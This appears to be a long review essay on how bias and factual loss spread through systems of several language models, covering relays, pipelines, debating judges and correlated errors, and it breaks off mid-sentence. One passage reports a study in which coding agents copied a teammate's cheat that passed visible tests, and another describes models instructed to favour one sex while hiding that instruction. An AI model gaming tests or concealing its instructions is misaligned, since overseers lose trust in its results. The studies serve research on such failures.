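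Li and colleagues counted the top choices of the last model in a four-model DeepSeek-V3 chain across all 70 scenarios and found that it favored younger people, women and Black people. The paper gives no matching count for the first model, so the preference may have been just as strong at the start, in which case the chain would have passed it on without amplifying it.

The most serious problem is probably the instructions, which told models to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics" when choosing. A bank would normally tell its models to ignore those characteristics, and in many countries the law would require it to. The format also pushed models to compare people, although the models could answer with nearly equal probabilities. Li and colleagues report no chain without the demographic instruction, so their results cannot separate a model's own tendency to discriminate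 from its compliance with that instruction.

All eight models in the main tests date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever it has just read. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers on fill-in-the-blank scenarios and found that newer models were less sycophantic than their predecessors at four of the six. Some of the differences were small. On a five-level scale of deference to authority, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.73 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.54. On a related scale of deference about facts, the newer model scored slightly worse, at 1.39 against 1.36. If sycophancy does drive the growth, chains of newer models should show less of it, but this remains a prediction because Bosnjakovic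 tested models one at a time.

### One sentence about young achievers

Li and colleagues also gave a Gemini model a scenario in which three salespeople, aged 40, 60 and 90, apply for a work visa to the United States with the same qualifications. The model assigned them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and explained that it was dividing the probability as evenly as it could. They then added a general remark to the question: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society."

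The first model in the chain now gave the 40-year-old 0.6 and the 90-year-old 0.1. The second raised the 40-year-old to 0.7, and the third and fourth repeated its numbers. The added sentence raised the Gini coefficient of the first answer from 0.067 to 0.333, and the rest of the chain raised it only to 0.400. About four fifths of the change therefore happened before any model had read another's answer, although the paper presents the result as a cascade.

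The sentence is less neutral than the paper claims, because it links youth with achievement in a question where age is almost the only difference between the candidates, and the experimenters introduced it with an instruction to consider it. The models' answers acknowledged this. The first answer stated that it followed the prompt's instruction to use demographic factors and the supplied context, and added that real visa decisions must not discriminate by age. The test does show that a retrieved document could tip a close decision without containing a false statement or a hidden command. However, it covers only one scenario, and it is unclear which model was used, since the paper's figure names Gemini 3.1 Pro and its appendix names Gemini 2.5 Pro.

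### Passing a text from model to model

Text relays avoid several of these problems because they don't ask models to choose between people. In a relay, one model rewrites a text, and each later model rewrites the previous version without seeing the original. Experimenters then compare the last version with the first. The later models have less information than those in the chains that Li and colleagues used, where every model could see the question.

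Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 relays of 50 steps each, using six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it. Automatic tools then scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length in characters. A classifier estimated how likely the text was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful, and a formula based on sentence length and hard words estimated how difficult it was to read.

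Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero. In the terms used for bias, its amplification factor was well below 1, so repeated processing can remove an unwanted property as well as strengthen one. The other three properties changed in less uniform ways:

- How positive a text was changed little during rephrasing, but the two freer tasks pushed it upwards.
- Reading difficulty could survive one rewrite and then change dramatically over many.
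- GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

Freer tasks pulled texts more strongly towards each model's typical output. Continuing a text had the strongest pull and rephrasing the weakest. The pull was weaker for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini than for several other models. The results held with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions.

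Testing models on a single step can also rank them wrongly for a long chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. For a chain of two or three models, the first-step result might still be the better guide.

### Translation and lost facts

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) directly measured factual accuracy, for which toxicity and length are poor proxies. They took 450 English passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and had models translate each into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the individual facts in each version against the original.

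When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back, it kept the figure 50,000 but changed almost all of its context. In the original story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips, a bus received a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

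Factual loss depended heavily on the intermediate language. On news articles, Llama's rate of loss was 0.004 through French and 0.018 through Thai, by the study's measure. Mistral 7B did worse in both, at 0.007 and 0.038. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less Thai. A bank that translated foreign documents before assessing them could therefore treat applicants unequally even if its models had no bias for or against any nationality, because some applicants' files would lose more facts in translation than others.

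Mixing models had no consistent effect. When Llama and Mistral shared the work at random, the rate of factual loss through French was 0.007, the same as Mistral's alone to three decimal places. Through Thai it was 0.035, slightly lower than Mistral's alone and much higher than Llama's. In repeated rephrasing in English, a mixture of three models lost more than any one of them alone. Mixed models working through several languages lost facts at rates of 0.034 to 0.038, about as fast as Mistral alone through Thai. With four intermediate languages in each round, the factual accuracy score had dropped to 0.054 out of 1 by the tenth round.

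Two measures reduced the damage, at least in tests with Llama on 30 news articles. The first was lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. With almost no randomness, accuracy in translation through French dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The second was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, which preserved more facts than a bare request to translate. Both are easy to apply, but a low temperature only makes the model's output more consistent, so an error from the first round would stay in the text.

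### Which details disappear first

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which is closer to the instruction a summariser in a product might receive. They sent a 195-word article about a city's library renovation through 100 relays of 100 steps each and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. Asking a model at the end to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing.

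The name of the city survived in every relay, but quotations, percentages, durations, claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared, half of them within one to three steps. These early losses matter most for real products, which rarely have 100 stages. In the baker's loan file, the three months over which her income fell are a duration and the accountant's explanation is a claim, so both are among the types of detail that disappeared fastest. The amounts of money would probably have survived.

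In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same content but different degrees of certainty. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after repeated retelling all ended near 4.4. Hesitant texts became more confident and overconfident ones became less so, as the theory predicts. After enough retelling, a cautious assessor and a reckless one would sound much alike, and the reader would lose a useful signal about which to trust.

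A third text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained recognisable, and the share of texts that still acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. A judge model's rating of how strongly the text pushed a position rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale. The texts changed mostly through omission, which a test for slanted language alone would miss. People might miss it too. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

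The instruction to share "the important parts" asks the model to leave some things out, so some of this loss is expected. A relay may also fail either because a model omits something from its message or because the next model doesn't use what the message contains. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) adds two controls to separate these failures for knowledge about how to perform a task. Earlier relay studies did not measure such knowledge against known rules.

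### How much the instruction matters

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) challenges this kind of experiment more broadly. It reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and argues that many reported effects come from the wording of the prompts. Its researchers reran five of the experiments, including a relay of 15 models from a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. (They did not rerun the relays of Perez and colleagues, though they criticise them for having models paraphrase without any memory of their own.)

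The original relay instructions were to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The rerun compared that wording with a neutral request to relay the message and an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. It used GPT-3.5, with 20 starting texts and 100 relays for each instruction, and measured how close each version stayed to the original in meaning. Texts drifted significantly faster under the neutral instruction than under the accurate one. The difference between the neutral and inaccurate instructions was not significant (p = 0.079), but this is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to show that the two are equivalent. GPT-3.5 was also already several generations old.

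*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the faithful relays in the original study were an artefact of the instruction to be accurate. That is a fair criticism of a simulation of human gossip, because people who gossip aren't told to be accurate. In a product, though, the instruction is part of the system. A bank can tell its summariser to be accurate, and the summariser has no memory of earlier conversations either. For product builders, then, the rerun supports the other relay studies, in which Perez and colleagues found less drift in more constrained tasks and Mohamed and colleagues found less with stricter prompts.

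The goal in the instruction seems to matter more than its exact wording. When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two differently worded requests to rephrase a sentence, the wording affected the variety of the results less than the amount of randomness did. Alternating between different prompts, or between GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced more variety, but some sentences still came back repeatedly.

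An instruction that changes the models' goal can account for much of an apparent group effect. In another rerun, *The PIMMUR Principles* removed one sentence telling models to show confirmation bias, the habit of believing what fits one's existing views. The share of models that believed a false news story at the end fell from 56% to 33%. Li and colleagues asked the models in their chains to consider age, race and gender, so their experiment needs the same test. Rerunning the chains with an instruction to ignore these characteristics, and counting which groups the first and last models chose, would show how much of the growth in bias a bank should expect from its own system.

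## Experiments that plant a bias in one component

In a planted-bias experiment, researchers tell one or more models in a system to favour a group, run an otherwise identical system without that instruction, and attribute any difference in the results to it. This method can show how far a known bias spreads through a system and what stops it, but it reveals little about the biases that models already have, which Li and colleagues were trying to measure.

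### Telling a model to favour one sex

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in systems that predict whether students will pass a course. Their data come from two Portuguese secondary schools and cover 395 students in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese. Each record includes the student's sex, earlier grades, absences, study habits and family background. The researchers kept a fifth of the records for testing, so the mathematics results come from only 79 students.

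Wu and colleagues built three pipelines. In the simplest, a single model estimates each student's chance of failing. The second adds an explainer, a model that gives the predictor a summary of patterns in the data, including differences between the sexes. The third also has a conventional statistical predictor and a judge model. If the statistical predictor and the language model agree on the result, the system uses the statistical prediction. If they disagree, the judge decides. Within each run, the same language model fills every language-model role. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

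The planted instruction told chosen models to give female students (or male students, in other runs) "strongly more favorable consideration" in borderline cases. It also told them to keep their predictions accurate and not to mention the instruction. A model with this instruction is still meant to be right about most students, unlike a corrupted model built to give wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues measure the effect with Favor Bias Strength (FBS). Let $b$ be a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction and $r$ the rate with it. For the favoured group $f$ and the other group $o$,

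$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

The first bracket is the fall in the predicted failure rate for the favoured group, and the second is the rise for the other group. In an invented example, the ordinary pipeline predicts failure for 40% of female students and 30% of male students. After an instruction to favour female students, it predicts failure for 25% of female students and 35% of male students. The rate falls by 15 points for female students and rises by 5 for male students, so FBS is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

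In this example, the gap between the sexes is 10 points both before and after, but in opposite directions, so a measure of its size alone would show no change. FBS does show the change, but it does not measure fairness, since an instruction with an FBS of 0.10 could have given both groups the same failure rate.

On the mathematics data, single models told to favour female students shifted by between 0.088 (GPT-5.4) and 0.387 (Gemini 3). Pairing a biased explainer with an unbiased predictor is a better test of whether bias passes from model to model, because the predictor is not told to favour anyone. In this setup, Gemini 3 shifted by 0.228, about half the effect of instructing its predictor directly, and Qwen shifted by 0.145. The other three models shifted by less than 0.07 in either direction, little or no more than the statistical uncertainty. A slanted summary can therefore bias a later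 model, but it clearly did so in only two of the five models tested.

### What counts as amplification

Wu and colleagues conclude that biases planted in several models can have a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects, and that similar patterns appear across models. For the full pipeline, their mathematics results support this for only two of the five models. The table gives FBS when the instruction favours female students.

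| Model | Explainer, predictor and judge all biased | Largest effect of biasing one of them | Sum of the three separate effects | Single biased model, no pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.103 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.366 | 0.103 | 0.188 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.143 | 0.087 | 0.194 | 0.296 |

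For Gemini 3, the separate effects were 0.077 for the predictor, 0.103 for the explainer and 0.008 for the judge. Their sum, 0.188, is about half of the joint effect, and the difference is several times the statistical uncertainty. For GPT-5.4, the joint effect exceeds the sum by only 0.033. With about 40 test students of each sex, one or two changed predictions would account for that. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the joint effect is smaller than the sum. On the Portuguese data, the joint effect exceeds the sum for three models, but by less than 0.06, which could be due to chance.

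Whether a result counts as "amplified" depends on the baseline. Qwen's joint effect of 0.143 is 1.6 times the largest effect of biasing one role, about three quarters of the sum of the single-role effects, and about half the effect on a single model. All five models amplify the bias relative to the largest single-role effect, and two do relative to the sum. Only GPT-5.4 does relative to the effect on a single model, by a margin well within the uncertainty.

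Each baseline suits a different decision. A bank that tests its components separately and adds up the results should compare the joint effect with the sum, because if the joint effect is much larger, its tests underestimate the risk. A bank choosing between one model and a pipeline should compare the pipeline with the single model. On these figures, the full pipeline is less biased for four of the five models, even when every language model in it has the planted instruction.

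The same problem arises without planted bias. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) combines a model with a bias of 0.158 and one with a bias of 0.08. In one arrangement, the combination scored as low as 0.08, which is much better than the first model but no better than the second. Another system combined three models that each scored 0.115 or lower, and it scored above 0.13, making it more biased than any of its members.

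### A statistical predictor as a safeguard

The conventional predictor in the full pipeline combines 100 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It learns from past records and reads no prompt, so a planted instruction cannot affect it. When only the language-model predictor was biased towards female students in mathematics, average FBS was 0.205 in the two-model pipeline and 0.054 in the full one, which is 74% lower. Gemini 3's large bias dominates that average. The mean of the five models' separate reductions is 64%, and Claude's was only 30%. The full pipeline also lowered average FBS in the other tests of a biased predictor, by 94% for instructions to favour male students in mathematics and by 63% and 87% for the two directions in Portuguese.

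The reduction in FBS was much smaller when the explainer and judge were also biased. Average FBS in mathematics was then 0.157, only 30% below the 0.225 of the two-model pipeline with both models biased.

The layout helps explain both this weakness and why Gemini 3's joint effect exceeds the sum of its separate effects. Suppose the statistical predictor expects ten female students to fail. If an unbiased language model disagrees about one of them, a biased judge sees only that case and can change at most one prediction to a pass. If a biased language model disagrees about six, an unbiased judge could still side with the predictor every time. With both biased, all six students are predicted to pass, though the separate effects add up to only one student.

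Gemini 3's results fit this explanation. Biasing the judge alone had almost no effect, and biasing the explainer and predictor together gave an FBS of 0.141, but biasing all three raised it to 0.366. The safeguard keeps the separate effects small, so the joint effect looks large by comparison. In the two-model pipeline, which has no safeguard, Gemini 3's joint effect was well below the sum of the separate effects (0.497 against 0.704) but larger than the joint effect in the full pipeline. An operator using this design should take particular care to protect the judge's instructions, or send disagreements to a person.

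The test conditions favoured the statistical predictor. Its inputs included the grades from the two earlier periods of the year, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.9 between the second of those grades and the final grade. To train such a predictor, a bank would need many past loans with known outcomes, and the predictor could not use the accountant's letter unless someone first turned it into numbers or categories.

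FBS also misses any bias in the statistical predictor itself, because that bias is present with and without the instruction and cancels out. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) trained conventional models on the same student records. These models tended to predict lower mathematics grades and higher Portuguese grades for female students than for male students. Hiding the student's sex did not help in mathematics, where the distance between the two groups' predictions was 0.725 with that information and 0.736 without it. Removing everything that sex appeared to influence, including earlier grades, cut the distance to 0.116 but raised the typical error from about two grade points to about four.

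These findings also cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' explanation of another result. With a single model, the instruction to favour female students had a larger average effect in mathematics than the instruction to favour male students (0.246 against 0.095), and the reverse was true in Portuguese. They state that female students pass mathematics more often and male students pass Portuguese more often, and that models are easier to push towards a pattern already in the data. But Kim and Kim's models learned the opposite pattern from the same records. The 2021 survey agrees with Wu and colleagues about Portuguese, but its counts of male and female students appear to be swapped.

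If Kim and Kim's pattern is right, a simpler explanation is that leniency can help only students whom the model would otherwise fail, so it can have more effect in the group with more predicted failures. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that most of the shift came from fewer predicted failures in the favoured group. It might also explain why the largest FBS in Portuguese was about half the largest in mathematics, since, according to the survey, about a sixth of students failed Portuguese and a third failed mathematics.

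### A minority that never changes its mind

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) studied repeated discussion among 50 copies of Llama 3.2, unlike a pipeline, where each model produces output once. "Bias" here means a fixed extreme opinion on a policy, not a disadvantage to a social group. The models discussed AI safety regulation, vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change, and rated their opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most began at −1, 0 or 1, but up to ten always stayed at +2 and wrote new arguments each round. Every model read all the others' opinions and reasons, and those without a fixed opinion could move at most one step per round.

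After ten rounds with ten fixed models, the other models had moved an average of 1.49 towards +2 on AI safety and about 1.9 on the other three topics. Most of the change came in the first three rounds. Under the one-step rule, a model that starts at −1 needs three rounds to reach +2, so opinions moved almost as fast as the experiment allowed.

Some of this movement occurred even without the fixed models. With none present, the average shift was 0.02 on AI safety but between 0.66 and 0.78 on the other topics, because Llama 3.2 already leaned towards agreeing. On climate change, the shift was smaller with two fixed models (0.61) than with none (0.77). Subtracting the shift without fixed models leaves an effect of 1.1 to 1.5 points for a minority of one in five. The researchers fixed opinions only at +2, so it is unclear whether a minority could shift the models as far against their own leaning.

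Berjawi and colleagues compare these shifts with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard equation for how opinions change in a group. Each person's next opinion mixes their own first opinion with the average of what others now think:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ measures stubbornness. At $\lambda = 1$ nobody changes their opinion, and at $\lambda = 0$ people average the opinions around them. Some texts, including *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), use $\lambda$ for the opposite quantity, susceptibility to others. Experiments with small and medium-sized groups of people support the model, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017).

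Berjawi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for the ordinary participants and report an average shift of 0.47 with ten fixed opinions, compared with 1.49 or more for Llama. They report that the equation's opinions rise steadily over the ten rounds, and conclude that language models spread a minority's view faster and further than the classical model.

The conclusion about speed is doubtful because the published equation does not produce a steady rise. An ordinary participant starting at 0 has 49 neighbours, ten of them at +2, so the neighbours' average is about 0.41 and the participant moves to 0.20. The next two rounds bring the average to 0.29 and 0.32, and it settles near 0.34. About 94% of the change happens within three rounds, much as it did with Llama.

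Llama did shift more than the equation predicted, but the size of that gap depends on the choice of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the equation gives a shift of 1.49 after ten rounds, exactly Llama's figure for AI safety. It also comes close for six and eight fixed models, though it predicts too much movement for two (0.53, against 0.25 for Llama). The prompts probably explain such low stubbornness. They included each Llama model's opinion from the previous round but not its first one, whereas the equation pulls every participant back towards the first opinion in every round. Much of the difference may therefore come from which earlier opinions the prompts included, rather than from any special persuasive power in language.

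Other work supports this reading. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen equation describes ordinary groups of language models "surprisingly accurately" across several model families. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a constant to the equation for leanings that models acquire in training, which would account for the drift that Berjawi and colleagues saw without fixed models. In simulations with four models, *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that groups with no anchor to their first opinions compounded small distortions into a confident but wrong consensus, while anchored groups of the same models stayed close to the correct value. Showing each assessor its own first recommendation in every round would be an easy safeguard for the baker's bank to test, although it would also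 preserve wrong first impressions.

Berjawi and colleagues also report that the ordinary models' reasons came to resemble those of the fixed models, even where opinions had moved only moderately. An auditor who read only the reasons could therefore overestimate how far the models agreed. The evidence for this change is thin, because the researchers measured similarity only in the last round and their formula, which compares each text with those of the fixed models, can't be applied to the baseline without fixed models.

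Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, planted social bias in a discussion by telling randomly chosen models which group to favour or disfavour. The models discussed questions that invite stereotypes, where the correct answer is always that there isn't enough information. In groups of 16 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, two instructed models noticeably reduced the share of discussions that ended free of stereotypes, while the share stayed fairly stable in groups of GPT-4o-mini. But the paper's formula counts a discussion as failed if even one model ends with a stereotyped answer, so an instructed model could lower the score without persuading any other model.

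Nguyen and colleagues also found that adding more neutral models was a better defence than warning the models about suspicious messages or giving them an invented memory of refusing one. Even so, only 3% to 6% of the Llama discussions under attack in these tests ended free of stereotypes. The paper's chart rescales these values to between 0.4 and 0.5, which makes them look far better.

### A preregistered test of how conduct spreads

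Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating by coding agents. The work did not study social bias, but its design addresses two weaknesses of the bias experiments. Before each of 17 experiments, Vaid recorded the sample size, main outcome, analysis and expected range of results, which makes it harder to single out a striking comparison afterwards, such as Gemini 3's joint effect. Many of the experiments also changed only one feature at a time. For example, agents saw the same cheat by a teammate with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it, compared with 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also traced much of the cheating in new teams to one sentence explaining that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working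 alone cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The chains that Li and colleagues tested had no such control. Vaid's results may not generalize, however, because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5, shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

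## Experiments on models that debate, vote on or judge each other's answers

Debates, votes and panels of judges all depend on one model catching errors that another missed. In experiments, some panels reduced a bias and others left it unchanged. One kind of debate made verdicts less reliable after a single exchange.

### Four biases in judge models

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied judge models that score two answers to the same question. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. The researchers changed one feature of the prompt at a time and checked whether the verdict changed.

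- For position bias, they swapped the two answers.
- For verbosity bias, they replaced the second answer with a longer version that was meant to be no better.
- For bandwagon bias, a tendency to follow the majority, they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.
- For chain-of-thought bias, they asked the judge to reason through the question before it read the answers.

The measure is the consistency rate, the share of comparisons in which the verdict stays the same after the change. The experiments used 480 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a collection of human preferences. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Working alone, they were consistent in 69% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model and the bias.

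A low score is harder to interpret for chain-of-thought bias than for answer-order bias. A judge that reasons first may change its verdict for the better, but a change is clearly a fault when only the order of the answers differs.

### One round of debate

In each debate, a judge gave a verdict, and a critic objected and gave its own. The judge then kept or revised its verdict, for up to three rounds. Consistency fell in the first round for all nine pairings of judge and critic, on both sets of questions and for all four biases. It fell by an average of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 10). The fall was 11 points for chain-of-thought bias, 9 for position, 8 for verbosity and 4 for bandwagon. Two more rounds recovered less than one point for any of the four biases.

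The choice of critic greatly affected the judge's consistency. On MT-Bench, the Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77% of the time when it worked alone. With Llama as its critic, that fell to 75% after one round. With DeepSeek-V3 it fell to 59%, even though DeepSeek-V3 had the best position consistency of the four models when judging alone.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. One possible reason is that both the critic and the judge read the altered prompt. If the prompt includes a false statement that most people prefer answer B, the critic may repeat it to the judge as an argument.

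But the critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree, and the researchers strengthened that instruction until every model reliably did. Pressure to disagree could make verdicts unstable without making the judge favour either position more. If a judge were 80% consistent and debate reversed its verdict at random in 10% of comparisons, consistency would fall to about 69%, a larger drop than the average in the experiment. Running the same debate twice would show how much of the drop comes from this instability.

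Taking the majority verdict of several debates would reduce instability, but it would not correct a preference for whichever answer comes first.

### Judges that review other judges

Ma and colleagues also tested a reviewing judge, which reads the verdicts of two to four other judges in shuffled order and either picks the best one or writes its own. Its average consistency was only 1.4 points lower than a single judge's, and its position bias was not significantly different.

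With two judges to review, consistency was significantly lower than for a single judge, but with three or four it was about the same. In one of the best individual results, GPT-4o-mini reviewed four judges and wrote its own verdict, and its position consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 79% to 85%. Across all three reviewing models, the gain in this set-up was 2.7 points, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. This was the only significant improvement in 24 such tests, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's introduction states that writing a new verdict reduces bias more than picking one, but the difference in its test was only 0.4 points (p = 0.076).

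Reviewing therefore did much less harm than debate, but it rarely beat a single judge and cost several times as much to run. It also differed from debate in more than layout. The reviewed judges reached their verdicts independently, and the reviewer was not told to disagree with them. Either difference could explain the better result.

### A critic corrected for answer order

Ma and colleagues tested whether one corrected model could fix the others. They made an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, the critic and corrected it with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that neither answer counts as coming first.

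After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench was 83%, compared with 79% when it judged alone and 65% when it debated another copy of itself. On CALM-Alignment, its consistency was 82%, up from 79% alone. Llama's consistency was about the same as alone on MT-Bench, at 82%, and fell from 82% to 79% on CALM-Alignment. For Llama, the corrected critic at best prevented the loss of consistency that debate would otherwise cause.

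Adding the corrected model to the judges under review had little effect. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed a full panel on MT-Bench and chose the best verdict, consistency was 80% with the corrected model and 82% without it. Reviewing judges picked the corrected model's verdicts less often than they would have by chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that reviewers respond to persuasive explanations, which an older model may write less well.

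A bank could deal with position bias more simply by showing one judge the two recommendations in both orders and sending the file to a person when the verdicts differ.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. The obvious precaution is to use a judge from outside the panel. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is enough or whether judges also favour models that resemble them.

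They needed a measure of similarity that does not simply reward accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. The result is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option. Unrelated models would agree on about 81% of questions. If these two agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46.

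Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because weaker models tend to resemble good judges less. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still significant for every judge. They were generally lower for the larger judges.

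Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Shared mistakes are enough to make a judge overrate similar models. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each judge marked other models by comparing their answers with its own. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. Hiding the models' names would not prevent either error.

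Self-preference could also carry one model's style through a fusion stage. Suppose a judge scores three equally good drafts, one of them from its own model, and its scores include random error. If it gives its own model's draft a bonus of half the standard deviation of that error, it will pick that draft about 48% of the time instead of 33%. If the same model also writes the final answer, as in OpenRouter's default arrangement, its phrasing and emphasis can replace those of the other drafts even when it picks another model's draft. The panel's answer would then be largely in one model's style. This is an inference, because Goel and colleagues measured marks for correctness, not the style of merged text. They also found a correlation, which does not prove that similarity itself raises the marks.

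### How often models from different companies make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same errors, which mixing providers is supposed to protect a panel against. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

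Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement on questions both got wrong was about 13 percentage points higher. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, coming from the same company added 7, and sharing a base architecture added another 8. Using models from several companies therefore helps, but how much depends on the set of models. An operator that combines the most accurate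 model from each company may get less diversity than expected.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend using their own measure. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity increased with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Question difficulty seems to explain little of this increase. Good models fail mainly on hard questions, but similarity was only slightly higher on those questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

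Errors in the answer keys could contribute to both results. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake, and this will happen more often to good models than to poor ones. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more similar to each other, or less.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using ratings of real résumés. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random, ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models were right to agree. But a qualified person whom the models underrate would gain little from applying to more firms, and the baker might gain little from applying to a second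 bank that used another company's model.

### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three work as a single source with some noise, so asking all of them adds little to asking one.

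These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Spiro defines a forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them move together. Imagine two people who each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, without knowing anything about the question or each other. If half the events happen, each person's error has a variance of 1/12 from the random number plus 1/4 from the outcome, and the two people share only the 1/4. The correlation of their errors is then

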